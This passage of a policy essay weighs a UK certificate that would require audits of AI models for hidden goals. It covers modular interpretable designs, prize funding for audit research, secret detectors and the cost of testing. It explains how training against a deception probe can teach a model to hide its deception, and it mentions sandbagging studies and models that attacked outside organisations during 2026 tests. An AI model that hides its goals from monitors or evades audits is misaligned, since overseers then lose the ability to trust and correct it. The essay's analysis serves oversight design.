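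Developers could instead design models that are easier to interpret. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, recommend building models from separate modules, keeping activations sparse so that each unit has fewer meanings, and adding "audit hooks" that keep a permanent record of the model's internal states. They say both that such constraints reduce a model's raw capacity and that the constraints might not reduce its capability. Nobody can tell how much capability would be lost until someone builds a frontier model this way. If the loss is large, developers will avoid such designs unless their competitors have to use them too.

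A modular design would make a wrong goal easier to see only if the modules were labelled correctly. The warehouse firm could build a robot with a separate module called "fragility detector" and train it on the usual parcels. The module would learn to detect red rather than fragility. An auditor would find that it controlled every delivery to the padded bay, as intended, and might trust the robot more than one without separate modules. Sengupta and colleagues warn of "explanation theater", in which a convincing story about a model fails under scrutiny. They also note that people have manipulated SHAP, a popular method for explaining individual decisions, to credit harmless factors when the model was using sensitive ones.

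### Paying for the missing evidence

Governments could also fund the research before they demand its results. Britain has begun to do some of this. AISI announced funding for 60 alignment research projects in February 2026, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes a government-backed centre with £10.5 million to develop rigorous standards for AI models. *Assuring growth* (2024), a briefing by the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, proposed spending £50 million on prizes and payments for reaching specific technical goals, and a three-year roadmap towards mandatory standards for assuring AI systems.

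Prizes suit this problem because the funder can state the result it wants without choosing a method. It could pay the first team whose audit finds, say, 90% of the goals in a secret set of models and wrongly flags no more than 5% of the sound models. To run the contest, the funder would have to build hundreds of varied test models, which a certificate would need anyway. If nobody won, the government would learn that a certificate was premature, and no developer would have lost access to a market in the meantime. The main drawback is that funding does nothing about models released before the research succeeds.

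### Training a model to pass

Any certificate gives developers a reason to make the detector go quiet, and they can do this without removing the goal. Suppose that a developer penalises a model during training whenever a probe reports deception:

total loss = L + λ*s*(**a**)

L is the ordinary training loss, *s*(**a**) is the probe's score on the activations, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Training can reduce this penalty either by making the model stop deceiving or by moving the traces of its deception to a part of the activations that the probe does not read. The penalty is the same either way, so the developer cannot tell from the score which has happened. The same ambiguity produced the robot's wrong goal, and it now affects the tool meant to find such goals.

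Retraining a model after every failed audit can have the same effect by accident, though more slowly. A certificate would give developers more reason to retrain in this way, because a failed audit would keep them out of the market.

A regulator could forbid training on the detector's output and inspect the training records, but this would not stop developers from retraining until a model passed. The regulator could also keep some detectors secret. Brundage and colleagues recommend test environments in which the company can neither observe nor influence the tests, to prevent "teaching to the test". Evaluators could measure how well secrecy works by planting goals in copies of a model, training those copies to evade the published detector, and recording how many the secret detectors still catch. The sandbagging game did not measure this, because its rules barred such training. Secret detectors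 may also fail if they are similar to the published ones. EleutherAI's anomaly detectors, for example, tended to fail on the same tasks as each other.

All this planting and testing takes a lot of work. The sandbagging game's blue team spent 160 hours on five models in its first phase, or 32 hours per model. At that pace, 299 models would take about 9,600 hours, or five to six years of full-time work for one person. AI agents could do it faster, but evaluators would then have to measure the agents' detection rate. For the largest developers, time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. If Upadhyay and colleagues' estimate is about right, several million dollars a year is only a few percent of the cost of one frontier training run. A delay of several months, however, could let a competitor overtake them.

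Some developers would avoid the audit by blocking British users, and the UK might then lose useful models without making anyone else safer. The outline answers that the British and European markets together are about as large as the American one, but this argument assumes that the EU would adopt a matching requirement. Enforcement would be hardest for models whose weights anyone can download, since blocking an app or a payment does not remove copies that people already have.

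The certificate would also apply only when a developer offers a model to the public. That would have been too late for the models that attacked outside organisations during tests in 2026. A developer that failed the audit, or was waiting months for a result, could keep using the model internally, and it might write much of the code for its successor.
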